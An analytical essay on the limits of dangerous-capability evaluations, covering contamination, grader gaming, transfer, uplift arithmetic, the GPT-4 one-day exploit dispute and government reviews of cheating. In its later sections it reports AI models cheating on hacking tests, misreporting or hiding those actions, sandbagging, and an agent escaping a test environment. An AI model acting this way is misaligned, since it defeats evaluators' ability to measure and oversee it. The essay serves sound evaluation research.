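# Why a successful dangerous-capability demonstration is not a clean lower bound on risk

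## What a passed test is usually taken to prove

Before releasing a new AI model, developers test it for skills that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through the production of a virus. Government institutes and independent groups run similar tests. Under a typical company safety framework, if a model reaches a certain level of a dangerous skill, the company applies certain safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

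When a model passes a dangerous-capability test, people usually conclude that it can do at least what the test required, and often that the danger is at least as great as that ability suggests. Either conclusion can be wrong, because the model may have passed without having the skill the test was meant to measure, and a model that has the skill may still not cause the harm. Neither error would mean the model is safe, since it may also be able to do more than any test has shown.

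### The parts of a test

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. For instance, a tester might give a model access to a web server with a deliberate flaw and ask it to read a file that outsiders should not be able to open. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether the run passed. A program would be enough here, since it only has to compare the text the model submits with the text in the file. The transcript is the record of the model's reasoning, actions and results during the run. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the model's full ability by trying out prompts and tools, and sometimes by training it further.

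Testers can rarely use the harmful act itself. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring how much AI helps people do harm, therefore recommends proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler tasks that stand in for harmful ones. For example, testers might ask volunteers to produce a harmless virus instead of a lethal one. The value of a proxy task depends on transfer, meaning how well success on it carries over to the real task.

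A threat model describes who would cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses one in which a single person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Such an attacker would have to find a suitable virus, acquire the laboratory skill to make it, and plan an operation that gets past the police and the companies that screen DNA orders. A test of laboratory knowledge is relevant to only the second of these steps.

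### Why failure and success count differently

Evaluators tend to treat a failed test as weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, and a passed test as strong evidence that it has one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that no principled method exists for telling whether testers have elicited everything a model can do, so a failure may only show that they did not try hard enough or in the right way. In one test they cite, models had to exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the end of a block of memory. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. With new tools from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

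A passed test seems to leave no such doubt. Barnett and Thiergart write that completing a task "conclusively establishes the presence" of the capabilities demonstrated. The demonstrated skill is then a lower bound, meaning that the system's true capability is at least that high.

Barnett and Thiergart caution that a skill a model shows in one setting may carry over only partly to another, and that nobody can say in advance how far. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set. That prediction extends to real tasks only if the test questions are a good proxy for them. They focus on the possibility that a model does better in real settings than it did in the test, but the same uncertainty means it could also do worse.

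The asymmetric reading has since become standard. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it "by now a commonplace of AI evaluation" that tests bound capability only from below, and quotes Barnett and Thiergart on the point. Mahran's own theorem is narrower. It shows that a pass can certify a floor on which inputs a model can tell apart, an ability that is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task. In Mahran's central test, the model must return something the evaluator cannot distinguish from the input. A system can pass by merely copying that input, which proves nothing about its competence.

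A formal version of the reading makes its hidden premise easier to see. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, line up tests along a single scale of danger, y, and write M(y) = 1 when the model passes the test at level y. Their estimate of how dangerous the model is, ŷ, is the highest level it passed:

ŷ = sup { y : M(y) = 1 }

Let yₜ be the model's true level and r(u) the rate at which tests around level u detect an ability the model really has. The probability that the estimate is at or below some level y is then exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y to yₜ. Suppose the true level is 8, a company has set its alarm threshold at 6, and r is 0.5 throughout. The tests then fail to show that the model has passed the threshold with probability exp(−1), or about 37%. More sensitive tests lower that probability and move the estimate closer to 8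 from below.

If a model's true level is 8, the highest level it passes can never be above 8, because Bova and colleagues assume that a model fails every test above its true level. This assumption excludes false passes, which are runs that the grader scores as successes although the model did not do what the testers meant to measure. Without it, using the highest level passed as the estimate is risky, since a single false pass at level 9 would make the estimate too high. With twenty tests above the true level, each with an independent 2% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, about 33%. Adding more tests at the dangerous end therefore helps to detect real abilities but also raises the chance of a false pass.

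### The opposite asymmetry

In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Luca Righetti, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, looks at biology tests and reaches nearly the reverse conclusion. If a model fails one of these tests, he writes, it is probably safe, but "if it succeeds, it's still not clear whether it's actually dangerous."

Each time a model passes a biology test, skeptics can reply that the real task is harder. When models scored among the top 1% of entrants in the Biology Olympiad, skeptics answered that the questions only called for facts anyone could look up. The UK's AI Safety Institute then had experts write questions that a web search would not settle, and models did about as well as PhD students who had an hour and the internet for each one. Those questions still tested knowledge, but working biologists also have to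 adapt a procedure to their own laboratory and find out why it went wrong. On a test of such troubleshooting from the startup FutureHouse, models at the time fell well short of PhD-level researchers. Even a model that passed this test might be of little use to a layperson who has never held a pipette and does not know what to ask.

Righetti does not take this as comfort. His fear is that models will match experts on every available test while decision-makers still find the evidence too thin to justify costly precautions, and that if the models are in fact dangerous, nobody will have a test ready that could show it. He proposes to start from the other end, with a trial demanding enough that people agree beforehand what a success would mean. Non-experts would get $50,000, three months and a basic laboratory to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor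 and half with only the internet. (Researchers have since run a laboratory trial with novices, though on a narrower set of tasks.)

When a model passes a test, the two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett and Thiergart write about capability and Righetti writes about danger. A model can have a skill that isn't the missing ingredient in any attack. They do disagree about failed tests, and there Barnett and Thiergart have the stronger argument. Righetti acknowledges in footnotes that FutureHouse let the human experts use tools but gave the models none, so the test conditions may explain some of the models' shortfall.

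### Six links from a pass to harm

Inferring added danger from a passed test depends on a chain of six claims: a grader scored a run as a pass, the model actually solved the task, it could do so repeatedly, the skill transfers to real conditions, someone tries to misuse it, and the attempt causes harm beyond what would have happened anyway.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examine the earlier part of this chain. They say decisions about deploying AI agents, systems that plan and act over many steps, rest on two inferences: from score to capability, and from capability to real-world use. To find out where these inferences fail, they read hundreds of transcripts and the reports of several testing organizations.

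An agent can pass a test in many ways without genuinely solving the task. Some agents in hacking tests found the answers on blogs, and some coding agents looked up a later version of the program that already contained the fix. Both are forms of contamination, which means access to a test's answers, either from training data or during the test. Other agents altered the code that scored them. Bengio and colleagues mention that scores can also be inflated by multiple-choice questions that a model can get right by a shortcut. Errors that lower scores are common as well. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug that led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on a set of software tasks, and cases in which broken tools caused at least half of the failures. A pass rate alone does not show which kind of error dominates.

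How repeatable a result appears depends on how the testers count successes. An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts has only a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row, while one that succeeds on 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five. A tester who reported the second as "solved" and the first as "not reliably solved" would rank the weaker agent higher. Which figure matters depends on the threat model. One success in five is plenty for a criminal who can easily try a thousand websites, but much less useful to someone whose every attempt takes months and risks arrest.

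On whether test results transfer to real use, Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding about SWE-Bench, which automatically checks solutions to real problems in open-source software. The software's maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass. But the transcripts also contained evidence that agents can do better in real use than in tests. The performance of hacking agents kept rising as testers allowed them more text to work with, over several orders of magnitude, so an attacker with a larger budget than the testers might get further than they did.

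*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests measuring how well results on a proxy task transfer to other tasks. Researchers would measure how similar the tasks are, then check how well proxy results predict results on tasks within a set range of similarity, before extending the findings to less similar tasks. Its example of strong predictive performance is an R² above 0.25 on new data. A proxy that just cleared this threshold would leave nearly three quarters of the variation in results unexplained, so it would be a weak basis for claiming a bound.

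The last two links lie outside the model. Someone has to want to do the harm and then try, and the model has to help them do better than they could with the resources they would otherwise have. This improvement is called uplift. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* asked what would follow if both groups in Righetti's proposed trial did well. The reply was that this would be bad news, but the AI would not be the cause, so safeguards on the model would probably not reduce the risk.

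### Added risk as a product

The later links are easier to handle with some arithmetic. Added risk is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. For a single route to harm, let A be the number of attempts in a year, s1 the success rate of those attempts with the model, s0 the success rate without it, and D the damage per success. Expected harm is A × s1 × D with the model and A × s0 × D without it, so

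added risk = A × (s1 − s0) × D

A capability evaluation can at best provide evidence about s1. Suppose that it does this perfectly, with no false passes and complete transfer, and establishes that real attackers who use the model would succeed at least 20% of the time. What follows for added risk depends on what else the analyst knows:

| Known besides s1 ≥ 20% | Added risk is at least |
|---|---|
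| Nothing | no positive amount |
| A ≥ 50 and D ≥ $1 million | no positive amount, since s0 might also be 20% |
| A ≥ 50, D ≥ $1 million and s0 ≤ 19% | $0.5 million a year |
| A ≥ 50, D ≥ $1 million and s0 ≤ 5% | $7.5 million a year |

A lower bound on s1 therefore gives a lower bound on the product only together with lower bounds on A and D and an upper bound on s0. The bound on s0 is easy to overlook, but the bottom two rows have the same test result and their answers differ fifteenfold because of what people can already do without the model. For biology, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports experts' concern that uncertain data and the role of tacit knowledge in laboratory work make it difficult to set credible baselines. It also describes a growing gap between what anyone can demonstrate about models and what the most advanced ones can do in practice.

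The formula also simplifies by holding attempts (A) and damage (D) fixed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, and estimates a baseline without AI before estimating what AI changes. It stresses that a score on a standard test is not a measure of risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, and its models indicated that the AI of the time raised expected harm in seven. Attackers, attempts, success rates and damage all contributed to the increase. The estimates come from expert judgment and from language models playing the part of experts, and the paper advises against basing decisions on the exact figures, but the general point does not depend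 on them. If a model doubles the attempts from 50 to 100 a year and leaves the success rate at 5% and damage at $1 million per success, it adds $2.5 million a year in expected damage. The simple formula would put the added risk at zero. The fuller version subtracts the expected damage without the model from the expected damage with it: A₁ × s₁ × D₁ − A₀ × s₀ × D₀.

Righetti's 2025 report shows how much the risk implied by a single test result depends on other factors. He supposes that a randomized trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI also helps to write attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. To estimate deaths, he then has to estimate how many people have the relevant training, what share the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how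 often an attack would grow into an epidemic and how many people it would kill. He also doubles the share of science and engineering graduates who would try. In his central estimate, the chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. The 90% interval around the 14,000 runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the same model and arrived at a median of 8,000, with an interval from 550 to 250,000. The upper end of each interval is more than two hundred times the lower, even though the supposed test result is the same throughout.

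These figures don't set a ceiling either. Righetti's estimate covers one route, and he notes that anthrax and state programs would need separate analysis. When he adds the possibility that AI also helps to discover new viruses, the central estimate rises to 50,000 deaths a year. Total added risk depends on every route, including those nobody has thought to test, so a small or even zero result on one route is compatible with a large total. Even on the tested route, s1 may be far higher than the demonstration suggested, because the testers used weak tools or because the model was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). The first testers on buffer overflows correctly showed that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit some of the flaws, but they measured a success rate of 5%, which later rose to 100%.

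## GPT-4 and fifteen published software flaws

In April 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 could attack real software without human help. Their paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, became a standard reference on the hacking ability of language models. In 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* still cited its main result, an 87% success rate, as a demonstration of autonomous hacking. It is much less certain whether GPT-4 worked out the attacks or found them ready-made.

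### The experiment

A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that is public but that many users have not yet fixed. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the people who run the software don't know about. Most public flaws have a number and a short description in a shared catalogue called the CVE list.

Fang and colleagues recreated 15 one-day flaws in open-source software, most of it for websites, in a closed environment. The GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given their published descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. GPT-3.5, the open-source models they tested and two widely used scanning programs, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none. Fang and colleagues suggested that this might be an emergent capability, meaning one that appears in a stronger model but not in weaker ones. They also concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it.

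GPT-4's training data ended in November 2023, and 11 of the 15 flaws were published after that date. The other four might have appeared in its training data, so at least nine of its 13 successes involved flaws it could not have memorised.

News coverage claimed more than the paper did. Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) said that such agents could exploit most public vulnerabilities in real systems, but 15 flaws chosen partly because they were easy to reproduce can hardly represent the thousands that appear every year. TechSpot's headline, *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself*, misdescribed one-day flaws as zero-day flaws. The experiment's closest test of zero-day exploitation was the run without descriptions, in which GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws.

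### The public exploits

The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected within days. As Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, pointed out, a diagram in the paper showed that the agent could search the web. Rohlf found working exploits for 11 of the flaws online. Most were only a few lines long, and the US National Vulnerability Database linked to each of them from its entry on the flaw. (These need not be the same 11 that postdate GPT-4's training data, though at least seven flaws must belong to both groups.)

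Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw to see what it could do alone. GPT-4 failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain. Rohlf concluded that the agent had worked as an "intelligent scanner and crawler" that joined up existing code, and that the paper had not shown that GPT-4 could write exploits or hack autonomously.

Rohlf's evidence shows that the agent could have copied most of its exploits, not that it did, but that possibility is enough to undermine the stronger reading of the 87%. Transcripts would probably show whether the agent copied them, but Fang and colleagues published neither transcripts nor code, and they withheld their prompts at OpenAI's request. Copying also explains some of the results poorly. GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so at least two successes were on flaws with no public exploit that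 Rohlf knew of, although a detailed public write-up may have helped nearly as much. If a public exploit were enough to succeed, some of the weaker models should have succeeded too, assuming they had the same access to the web. Rohlf's own trial failed, but it tested one model with a bare description and no tools, and Barnett and Thiergart advise against reading much into failures of that kind.

The experiment therefore supports a claim about a whole system. GPT-4, with web search and a description of a known flaw, could complete an attack on most of a small set of flaws. This is a real lower bound on what that system could do, but its success may have depended partly on public exploits, and it is weak evidence of what GPT-4 could have done if nobody had written them.

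Fang and colleagues seem never to have answered Rohlf directly. The closest thing to a reply is a later experiment by the same group, first posted in June 2024. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) collected 14 flaws in web software, all newer than GPT-4's training data. They withheld the descriptions and checked by hand that the agents did not search for the flaws online. A planning agent explored each site, and a manager sent out agents that specialised in particular types of flaw. The agents together succeeded in 18% of single attempts and exploited 42% of the flaws when given five attempts at each. The original agent, working alone without descriptions, achieved about 4% and 21% on the same set.

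These agents still had help, but they had no exploit to copy. Each specialist had five or six documents about its type of flaw, and the prompts supplied whatever the attack required, such as a user account. In one transcript the agent exploited a different flaw from the one in the catalogue, which is hard to explain as a memorised answer. The 7% from the first experiment understated what GPT-4 could do without a description, since a better arrangement of agents achieved far more with the same generation of model.

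### How training data raises a score

When a model looks up answers during a test, it leaves a trace in the transcript. NIST, the US standards agency, has documented several such cases. Answers from training data are harder to detect, because a transcript rarely shows where a model learned something.

Exact copies are the simplest case. A developer trains a model on a large part of the public web, which includes a test question and its solution, and the model later reproduces the solution. Developers try to prevent this by deleting documents that share long strings of text with known tests, but these filters miss paraphrases. If a training document poses the same problem in other words, or with other names, a model that learns to solve it has learned to solve the test question. Near-duplicates can even raise scores on questions that have no copy in the training data, because the questions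 in a test often follow a common pattern, which the model learns by practicing on versions of some of them.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how common such duplicates are and how they affect scores. They use "soft contamination" to mean training on items that match a test question in content but differ in wording. They studied Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data, and searched about 260 gigabytes of that data, made up of 1% of the general text from the first stage of training and everything from the later stages. A program picked out the passages closest in meaning to each test question. A language model then judged whether learning to solve the problem in a passage would be enough to solve the test question.

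Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate of this kind, as did 76% of a set of problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. The Codeforces figure is probably too low because the search covered so little of the general text. The developers of Olmo 3 had filtered their data, but when Spiesberger and colleagues ran the standard filters on the duplicates they had found, the best filter removed only 6.5% of them.

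To find out whether duplicates matter, the group split each of three tests in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. They also gave it a related test to see whether it had improved at that kind of problem in general. The table shows its scores before and after training on the half it had not trained on.

| Test and training material | Untrained half | Related test |
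|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), exact copies | 66.0% → 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR, reworked versions | 66.0% → 87.9% | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), exact copies | 36.9% → 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% → 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% → 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
| MBPP, reworked versions | 46.4% → 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

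The largest gain is 22 percentage points, on MuSR questions that Olmo 3 had not seen in any version during this training. Texts that were only similar in topic to the questions produced no such gain. The improvements on MuSR and ZebraLogic did not carry over to the related test, but the reworked MBPP exercises also raised the score on HumanEval, another Python test, by nearly 12 points.

The flat results are weaker evidence than they look. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the test paired with MuSR, where random guessing gives about 24%, so it may have been too weak at those problems for any progress to show. The test paired with ZebraLogic is made up of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles.

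Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic proportion of reworked questions. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question, and mixed in reworked MuSR questions at that rate. This raised three small models' scores on the half of the questions not used in training by 10 to 11 points compared with training on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse in the later rounds.

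None of these tests concerns hacking, and the sparse direct evidence from security tests points the other way. *SEC-bench* (2025) compared 15 flaws from before the models' training cutoff with 15 from after it, and neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3 Haiku did consistently better on the older ones. *BenchChecker* (2026) mentions other security tests in which the cutoff made little difference. However, each flaw in a group of 15 counts for 6.7 percentage points, so *SEC-bench* could easily have missed a 10-point effect. Comparing dates also cannot rule out near-duplicates, because a flaw published after the cutoff may be of a type that programmers have been producing for decades.

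A fixed set of flaws also becomes a less reliable test with each new model, because newer training data is more likely to include those flaws. *AXE* (2026) raises this problem about PenForge, an automated attack tool whose underlying model has training data more recent than the flaws it is meant to exploit. The 11 flaws that GPT-4 could not have memorised in 2024 were public long before developers trained the models of 2026.

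### The coding test that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI found memorised answers in a test it had used to assess risk. In 2024 the company published SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up selection of 500 tasks from the coding test SWE-bench, each built around a real problem report. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a model's ability to complete such tasks on its own was a key part of the "medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's safety framework.

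OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting the scores. It describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the automatic checks required details that a correct fix did not need, such as a function name that was not in the problem report. In 18.8%, they tested for features that were not in the report.

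The 59.4% corresponds to 82 tasks, about 16% of the full set of 500. Such faults lower scores, so on this evidence alone the test would underestimate a model's skill. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, which added about 6 percentage points to its score. In one of them, the checks required a particular setting that the report did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew which version of the software had introduced the setting.

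OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to elicit what they had memorized. Each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

A model that can recite a fix might have been able to work it out anyway. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised code to estimate how much familiarity with it raised models' scores. They renamed files and functions, reordered code and rewrote passages without changing what the program did. Four models' scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6 to 14 points, though the model with the largest drop was tested only on the 300 tasks with the clearest signs of leakage. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%. On 110 tasks more recent than that model, it solved 17.3% with or without the disguise, which suggests that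 its score had not fallen simply because the disguise made the tasks harder.

GPT-5.4-mini kept about three quarters of its original score, so most of that score did not depend on recognising the code. The lost part may include some genuine skill, because the disguise hides more than the memorised fixes. Knowing a popular project well helps a programmer work faster in it, and would also help an attacker looking for a way in. Spiesberger and colleagues similarly fear that people will misread their results as "debunking" the abilities of language models, and they describe the gains as partly shallow rather than illusory.

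Some developers now correct for memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screens SWE-bench tasks for signs of it and leaves the suspicious ones out of its headline scores.

### Whether a memorised answer is still dangerous

Someone who takes the 87% at face value has a good reply, which is that an attacker does not care how a model gets an exploit. If the model recalls or fetches working code, the attacker can use it, and the victim is no better off than if the model had invented it.

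For known flaws, the reply holds as a claim about capability. The added risk may still be small, because anyone who can find an exploit through a link in a public database has little need for GPT-4 to reproduce it from its training data. For the 11 flaws with public exploits, the agent could still save an attacker the work of finding, adapting and running the code.

That saving can still matter. Rohlf, who is unimpressed by the 87% figure, grants that language models are very good at combining existing tools and scaling up slow manual work. Handing such work to an agent lets attackers reach more targets and lets people who couldn't have done it themselves try.

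The model's contribution is larger when a flaw is public but nobody has yet published an exploit, because the model has to write one rather than recall it. *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025) found that models could often write a working demonstration of a flaw from public information about it, and the National Vulnerability Database accepted 14 of the results. Attackers have time to use this ability because fixes reach users slowly. For the Firefox fixes that Anthropic studied in 2026, the median wait for release was 19 days, and business software commonly takes weeks or months.

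A model's ability to recall published exploits is even weaker evidence that it can exploit flaws nobody has disclosed. GPT-4's success rate fell from 87% to 7% when it wasn't given descriptions of the flaws, which suggested the same thing, although Zhu and colleagues later showed that the lower figure was partly due to how the agent was set up.

### Unpublished flaws in 2026

Models have improved so much since then that the dispute over GPT-4 is a poor guide to the present. *ZeroDayBench* tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1, all from late 2025, could find and repair 22 new critical flaws, and found that they could not yet do so unaided. Later models have gone well beyond that. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reviews several independent sets of tests and concludes that the leading models can discover flaws in real code and use them to break into realistic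 systems. In one case, Anthropic's Mythos built a browser exploit more reliable than the best earlier human attempts.

*ExploitGym* tests models on 898 real flaws. For each flaw, it supplies an input that triggers it, and the model has to develop that input into a working exploit. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). People had already found these flaws, so memory may have helped the models with some of them.

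Mythos's lead over cheaper models is also in dispute. A widely cited study by the security company AISLE seemed to show that their capabilities were close, but *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that AISLE asked the other models only to describe how an exploit might work, not to build and test one.

Memory cannot explain every recent success. PentesterLab (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI said one of its agents had escaped from a closed test environment through a zero-day flaw, which would have had no published exploit to recall or look up.

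## Hacking tests passed by unintended routes

A model can pass a hacking test without the skill the test is meant to measure, even if it has memorised nothing. It may find the answer during the run or do something else that the grader accepts. Government testers in the United States and Britain have checked their own results for both.

### What a flag proves

In a capture-the-flag contest, the organisers hide a secret string, called the flag, in each challenge, which is a practice system or file. Players find the flag by breaking into a server, decrypting a message or taking a program apart, and they submit it as proof. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) reports 192 such contests online in the first eight months of 2025. People who test AI models reuse old challenges because a program can check the flag. Cybench, one of the most widely used sets, has 40 challenges from four contests. Players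 often publish write-ups after a contest ends, so the solutions to many of these challenges are on the web, sometimes with the flag itself.

A correct flag proves that the model obtained the string, but not how. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) reviewed the transcripts of six recent models on 240 challenges from four test sets, including Cybench. The models recovered 1,056 flags. For 72.9% of these, the transcript showed the model carrying out an attack. For another 10.9%, the model worked out the flag in its reasoning without running an attack, and human reviewers confirmed the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, and on Cybench this share was 31%.

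For 151 of the unsupported flags, the practice system exposed the flag and the model read it without any visible attack. Only 17 cases involved memory or an outside source. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the system it was supposed to attack, so it found the organisers' published solution and took the flag from there.

These labels are a matter of judgment. Security researchers rechecked 92 cases without seeing the original verdicts and agreed with them on 93.5% of the genuine solves, but on only 86.7% of the cases in which a flag appeared without a demonstrated attack. On very easy challenges, the intended solution can look like a shortcut. Milner and colleagues also searched for suspicious flags by looking for keywords in the command that first produced each one. The search picked out 28.2% of the well-supported flags and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it didn't distinguish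 between them. Whether a command is legitimate analysis or a peek at the answer depends on what came before it, so a reviewer has to read the run in order.

### CAISI's review of its old transcripts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre within NIST, did this for its own past tests in 2025. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, count it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, even if the model broke no rule and did not mean to deceive anyone. CAISI's instructions for Cybench had never told models not to look up flags.

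CAISI divides cheating into solution contamination and grader gaming. In solution contamination, the model finds information during a run that gives away the solution and would not be available in the real situation the test imitates. CAISI treats memorised answers separately. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several language models read each transcript alongside the intended solution and rated their confidence that the agent had cheated. A case counted if the average rating was at least 5 out of 10, and staff checked every apparently successful case by hand.

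On Cybench, CAISI found four passes that used a flag or write-up from the web, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. It found none by the other models, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The four passes made up about 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts. Because models had different numbers of attempts, these counts do not mean that GPT-5 cheats three times as often as o3.

Grader gaming was more common on CVE-Bench, in which an agent has to exploit a known flaw in web software. The grader counts the exploit as successful if the agent causes a particular effect on the server, such as making it stop responding. On CAISI's private version, which has 15 tasks, Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o each produced the required effect at least once without using the intended flaw. For example, GPT-4o passed one task by overloading the server. Such passes made up 4.8% of the transcripts, and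 some tasks had loopholes that several models found.

The test's developers had noticed the problem too. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, reports that they became suspicious when an agent built on GPT-4o, by then a fairly weak model, kept passing a relatively complex task. The agent had caused the effect directly instead of making the vulnerable application cause it, and the grader did not distinguish between the two. Fixing three tasks lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%, and a stricter check on nine tasks lowered them by up to 32.5%.

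*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), sets out two conditions for a trustworthy pass. An agent should be able to complete the task only if it has the skill in question (task validity), and the grader should report a success only if the agent completed the task (outcome validity). A published flag breaks the first condition, and a grader that accepts any crash breaks the second. Of ten popular agent tests they examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. On one airline customer service test, an agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the tasks. Flaws of either kind can also make a capable agent fail, as in the faulty SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI found.

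CAISI presents its percentages as lower bounds because its reviewers may have missed cases. The percentages include only cheating that worked. Attempts were much more common, and many had no chance of working. For example, every model in CAISI's Cybench results tried to guess a flag on at least one task, but none guessed correctly.

### Attempted cheating in the UK's tests

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of attempts to cheat. AISI's hacking tests also ask a model to find a flag, within a defined scope and under stated rules. The study counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope or breaks the rules to take a shortcut to the goal. A language model read the full record of each run and looked for such actions. Nobody had prompted the tested models to cheat.

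According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI examined 475 runs of each model. All five attempted to cheat in some of them:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs each, two models with the same underlying rate could easily differ by three or four percentage points, so the order of neighbouring models means little. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and thinks how developers train a model matters a good deal. The monitor may have missed some attempts, so the measured rates are lower bounds.

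AISI's figures are rates of attempted cheating, not of false passes. An attempt may fail, and a model that tries a shortcut may go on to solve the task properly. Some press reports missed this distinction. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, for instance, has an accurate headline but then says that GPT-5.4 "cheated in 14.1 percent of test runs". AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before they publish any capability result, and the institute says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

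That assurance depends on how well reviewers can recognise cheating, and the models gave them little help. When AISI asked the models about their runs, they did not reliably mention what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may have been honest misunderstanding, because models that admitted the action often said the rules allowed it. Reviewers could not rely on the models' written reasoning either. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87%. AISI expects cheating to become harder to spot as models improve, and notes that cheating had already seriously affected another group's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

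### How much cheating raises scores

CAISI concluded that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, reports a much higher rate. The researchers gave 22 models web search and one attempt at each of 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. With no instruction against cheating, the models cheated in 78 of their 210 passes (37.1%). Those 78 passes were 15.4% of all runs, about fifty times CAISI's 0.3%.

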